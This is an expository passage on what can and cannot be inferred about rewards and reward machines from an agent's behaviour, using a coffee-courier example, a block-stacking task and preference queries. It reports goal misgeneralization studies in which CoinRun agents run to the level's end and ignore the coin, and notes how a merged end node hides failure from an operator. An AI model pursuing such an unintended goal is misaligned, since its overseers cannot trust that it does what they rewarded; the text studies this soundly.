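We call the old rewards the delivery scheme and the new ones the collection scheme. A courier that starts in the middle cell and walks C, n, O earns 0.81 under both: 0.9² × 1 under the delivery scheme and 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 under the collection scheme. Under the collection scheme, though, the courier seems to get its reward at the coffee machine and to hurry to the office only to stop the penalties.

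Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this transformation in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to help designers, who often add small rewards as hints to speed up learning. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Suppose a designer adds 0.5 for every step that ends at the coffee machine, to encourage the courier. The courier would then do best to stay there, walking into the wall for 0.5 per step, because a full delivery round now averages only 0.375. Hints based on a potential avoid this problem because they leave behaviour unchanged, which is also why an observer cannot detect them from behaviour.

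### How much freedom is left

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given softmax policy. Choose any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward has v as its value function and produces the policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The policy does not constrain v, so there is one free number for each state. The corridor's product MDP has four reachable states, each a pair of cell and node, so it has four free numbers.

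If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a | s), which describes an agent that never looks ahead and dislikes its less common moves. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert. For the courier with λ = 0.1, stepping from the middle cell into the office without coffee would earn −0.44, and walking into the office wall −0.22.

The coffee machine's nodes cannot support that interpretation, because the machine is in u₀ both times it reads O and so must give the same reward. Requiring the reward to depend only on the node and the label reduces the four free numbers in the corridor to two, the potentials of u₀ and u₁. Raising both equally adds a constant to every reward. If Φ(u₀) = 0 and Φ(u₁) = x, the courier receives 0.9x for collecting, −0.1x for each further step with coffee and 1 − x for delivering. The form of the machine therefore rules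 out many strange rewards, but leaves a continuous range from the delivery scheme at x = 0 to the collection scheme at x = 1.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational expert leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as an entropy-maximising one. They add that if an action has several possible outcomes, behaviour reveals only the average reward over those outcomes. Traces reveal slightly less than the policy, because they contain nothing about steps that the agent can never reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, so these limits do not depend on the world being small.

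Traces from a flawless expert leave far more open, since they don't show how much worse the other actions would have been. A reward of 1 for collecting and 1 for delivering produces the same best route as a reward for delivery alone, but the two rank bad policies differently. An agent that always goes left earns something under the first reward, and one that always goes right earns nothing. Under the second, both earn nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that such differences are possible in all but the most trivial environments. They would matter to anyone who used the inferred reward to train a learner that never quite reaches the optimum.

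Either scheme will work for training a replacement courier for the same corridor with the same discount factor, but someone negotiating the courier's contract would need to know which one is in force.

### Steps that no trace contains

If every episode ends with the first delivery, the record shows that reaching the office with coffee earns 1, but not whether the courier still has coffee afterwards. The next node in the entry for O in u₁ could therefore be either u₀ or u₁, as both fit the record.

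The earlier methods would fill this gap in different ways. A SAT solver may return either machine. Merging nodes in the order used for the trace nOnCnO sends the machine back to u₀, so the coffee is used up. The prior of Topper and colleagues favours inexhaustible coffee. None of these answers is based on evidence about whether the coffee runs out. The difference would appear on the first day that continued after a delivery.

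A step can also go unseen because it is rare or because the agent's behaviour afterwards reveals little. Shehab and colleagues ran into this problem with their second block-stacking task, called stack-avoid. The robot has to build one arrangement of blocks and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement on the way. They simulated demonstrations of 20 steps and counted the three-node machines that fitted:

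| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 40 |
| 500 | 77 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,771 | 4 |

The last three rows contain two distinct machines, allowing for renaming. If the robot builds the first arrangement and then enters the forbidden one, the task ends in one machine and continues unaffected in the other.

Using a thousand times as much data as the first thousand demonstrations supplied did not settle the point. The observer would need to see the robot go from the forbidden arrangement back to the first one often enough to compare its behaviour after returning with its usual behaviour there. But the robot moves at random after entering the forbidden arrangement, so it seldom returns to the first one within 20 steps.

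### When success and failure look alike

The three-node machines in that table are already smaller than the true one, which has four nodes. The true machine begins in a start node and moves to a second node once the robot has built the first arrangement. If the robot then builds the second arrangement, the machine moves to a success node and the robot receives 1 at every step forever. If the robot passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 immediately, the machine moves to a failure node, and the robot receives nothing from then on.

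In both the success and failure end nodes, the robot's reward doesn't depend on what it does, so it acts at random and its behaviour doesn't distinguish the two. The machine that Shehab and colleagues recovered from the exact policy after histories of up to eight labels merges them into a single end node.

The merged machine can still explain why the robot tries to succeed. A reward of 1 at every step forever has an initial discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), so the machine can give a single large reward for completing the second arrangement and a single small reward for entering the forbidden one. This is potential shaping again, with the success node's future rewards moved to the moment of entry. An agent trained on this machine would behave correctly, but an operator who checked on the robot by looking at the current node would see "finished" whether the robot had done the job or ruined it.

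Allowing four nodes doesn't recover the missing distinction. With histories of the same length, the solver found more than 1,000 four-node machines, since almost any use of the spare node is consistent with the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues conclude that recovering a machine of the true size requires longer histories. These might rule out some of the machines, but they could never single out the true one, because the robot cannot leave either end node and so no history of any length produces a negative example between them. The depth theorem is consistent with this, since it guarantees only a policy-equivalent machine.

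### Events that always occur together

The courier and the agent that likes pacing leave identical traces in the corridor, because every visit to the coffee machine is also a visit to the left wall. A finer label doesn't help if both events occur at exactly the same steps.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known experiment on this problem. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin, which gives the only reward. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have been identical on every training level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

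*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same outcome. *CoinRun* (2023) shows how easily someone could mistake such an agent for one with a moderate interest in coins. After training on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where its position was random. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent met most of its coins by chance and ran past the others.

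On the training levels, even a complete record of rewards would not show whether they were for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level. On a level where the coin has been moved, one recorded reward would show which. But an observer who applied IRL to this agent's demonstrations on the same level would infer a reward for reaching the end. That would fairly describe what the agent pursues, but it would be wrong about what its trainers rewarded.

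All three experiments used small agents trained on one game between 2021 and 2023, so they don't show how often newer systems learn the wrong goal. But the traces would be just as ambiguous for any agent, however capable.

### Changing the surroundings

The obvious remedy for confounded events is to separate them. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became less common as the researchers placed the coin at random more often during training. A little variation can be enough, as *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to pursue coins placed anywhere. Similarly, moving the coffee machine away from the wall distinguishes the courier from the pacer. New surroundings can also expose wrong transitions, as a second empty cell does for the machine that flips on every n.

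Observing experts in varied environments does not settle everything. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two experts with the same reward identify that reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result. The theorem assumes that the reward depends on the state and the action, but not on where the agent ends up. The term that shaping adds then contains the average potential of the next state. If the floor becomes slippery, that average changes, and a disguised reward that worked on the dry floor no longer produces the right behaviour.

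A reward machine gives reward according to the label that the agent reaches, so its shaping term adapts to any floor plan. The collection scheme and the delivery scheme therefore differ by the same cancelling sum in every building. Two couriers with γ = 0.9, one on each scheme, would behave alike however many buildings we observed, so we could not tell them apart. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition. Behaviour in two environments cannot determine the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

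It is also risky to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if the evidence fixes only the average reward over an action's outcomes, and the probabilities of those outcomes then change, the inferred reward for that action can take any value. Their theorem allows a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. A reward machine is less vulnerable to this problem because all steps with the same node and label share one reward, but if no step in the first environment used an entry, its value is still a guess in the second.

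### Impatience and deadlines

The collection scheme imitates the delivery scheme only for a courier with the discount factor used to construct it. Consider an impatient courier with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, who faces the same two schemes. The table shows how often each courier takes the wrong turn in the middle cell:

| Courier | Without coffee | With coffee |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, either scheme | 1.2% | 0.4% |
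| γ = 0.5, delivery scheme | 14% | 0.03% |
| γ = 0.5, collection scheme | 0.1% | 4% |

The impatient courier makes fewer mistakes when the money is one step away than when it is far off, so its mistakes show where the money is. Cao and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it also allows the two experts to have different discount factors. But the observer has to know both factors and be sure that both couriers face the same reward. If the factors are close together, the couriers behave only slightly differently, and Cao and colleagues warn that ordinary errors in estimating the policies may then obscure the answer.

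A known deadline can distinguish the two schemes with only one courier. The cancelling sum left a remainder of γᵀΦ(v_T), which vanishes over an endless future but not if the day ends after T steps. Suppose the courier is in the middle cell without coffee and has one step left. Under the delivery scheme it can earn nothing more, so it goes left or right with equal probability. Under the collection scheme, stepping left earns 0.9, and with λ = 0.1 the courier does so 99.99% of the time.

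Cao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for deterministic environments. If the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, episodes of d + 1 steps identify the reward up to a constant. A courier that starts in the office can stay there by walking into the wall, and it can reach every pair of cell and node within three steps. Four-step days therefore identify the coffee reward up to a constant if the observer knows the machine's transitions. The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the courier receives at closing time and how its policy changes as the deadline approaches. If the courier ignored the deadline, its behaviour would give the observer no extra information.

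A simple intervention is enough to close other gaps. Letting an episode continue after a delivery shows whether the coffee is used up. An observer who can place the robot in the forbidden arrangement doesn't have to wait for it to wander there. But placing the robot in the success or failure node doesn't help by itself, because it would act at random in both.

### Asking for verdicts

A question helps only if its answer would differ between the remaining candidates. Choosing which histories to ask an expert about can save a great deal of work, as the active method showed, but the expert's behaviour can't distinguish policy-equivalent machines, whichever history the observer chooses. To tell those machines apart, the observer has to ask about the reward.

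How useful a judgement is depends on the length of the behaviour judged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that neither exact scores for complete trajectories nor comparisons between them can rule out potential shaping, provided the potential is zero at the start. Comparisons between fragments do rule it out. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the observer can ask about every possible fragment, the answers determine the reward for every possible step.

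For example, the observer could ask a judge to compare a single step to the coffee machine with a single step to the office, both taken from the middle cell by an agent without coffee. Under the delivery scheme both steps earn 0, so the judge is equally likely to prefer either. Under the collection scheme the judge prefers the step to the coffee machine about 71% of the time. In the stacking task, a similar question could distinguish success from failure by comparing a step taken after a success with a step taken after a failure.

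A judge who makes mistakes is more useful here than one who doesn't, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how far apart two options are, while a perfect judge's choices show only which is better. This holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula and the observer asks each question many times. A person comparing fragments may also judge them by where they seem to lead. Such a judge would prefer the step towards the coffee machine even under the delivery scheme, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the scheme rewards collecting.

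Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also prove that two sources of evidence are more informative together than either is alone whenever each can settle something the other can't. They caution that most sources seem to leave similar things open as long as the environment stays the same. A good complement to demonstrations therefore has to be a different kind of evidence. A few recorded rewards would be enough, since a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for collecting rules out the collection scheme.

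### Letting a prior decide

When no further evidence is available, the observer can prefer simple rules. A prior that favours few non-zero rewards selects the delivery scheme, which has one, over the collection scheme, which has three. Most people would agree with that choice, but some firms pay on collection and charge for delay, and an observer with this prior would get their contracts wrong no matter how long the record is.

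A preference for few nodes is no safer. It correctly removes the coffee machine's redundant third node, but in the stacking task it removes the distinction between success and failure. The behaviour supports both removals equally well. The second is a mistake only because somebody cares whether the robot succeeded, which the traces do not show.

When several machines fit the traces, an observer can at least show the choice between them, by listing every machine that fits or describing the whole family, as the sliding scale between collection and delivery does. Shehab and colleagues could inspect the four surviving machines in the stacking task by hand and see that they differed in a single transition. A person would then know which question to ask next. A list of more than 1,000 surviving machines is too long to read, so the observer would first have to group them by their predictions.
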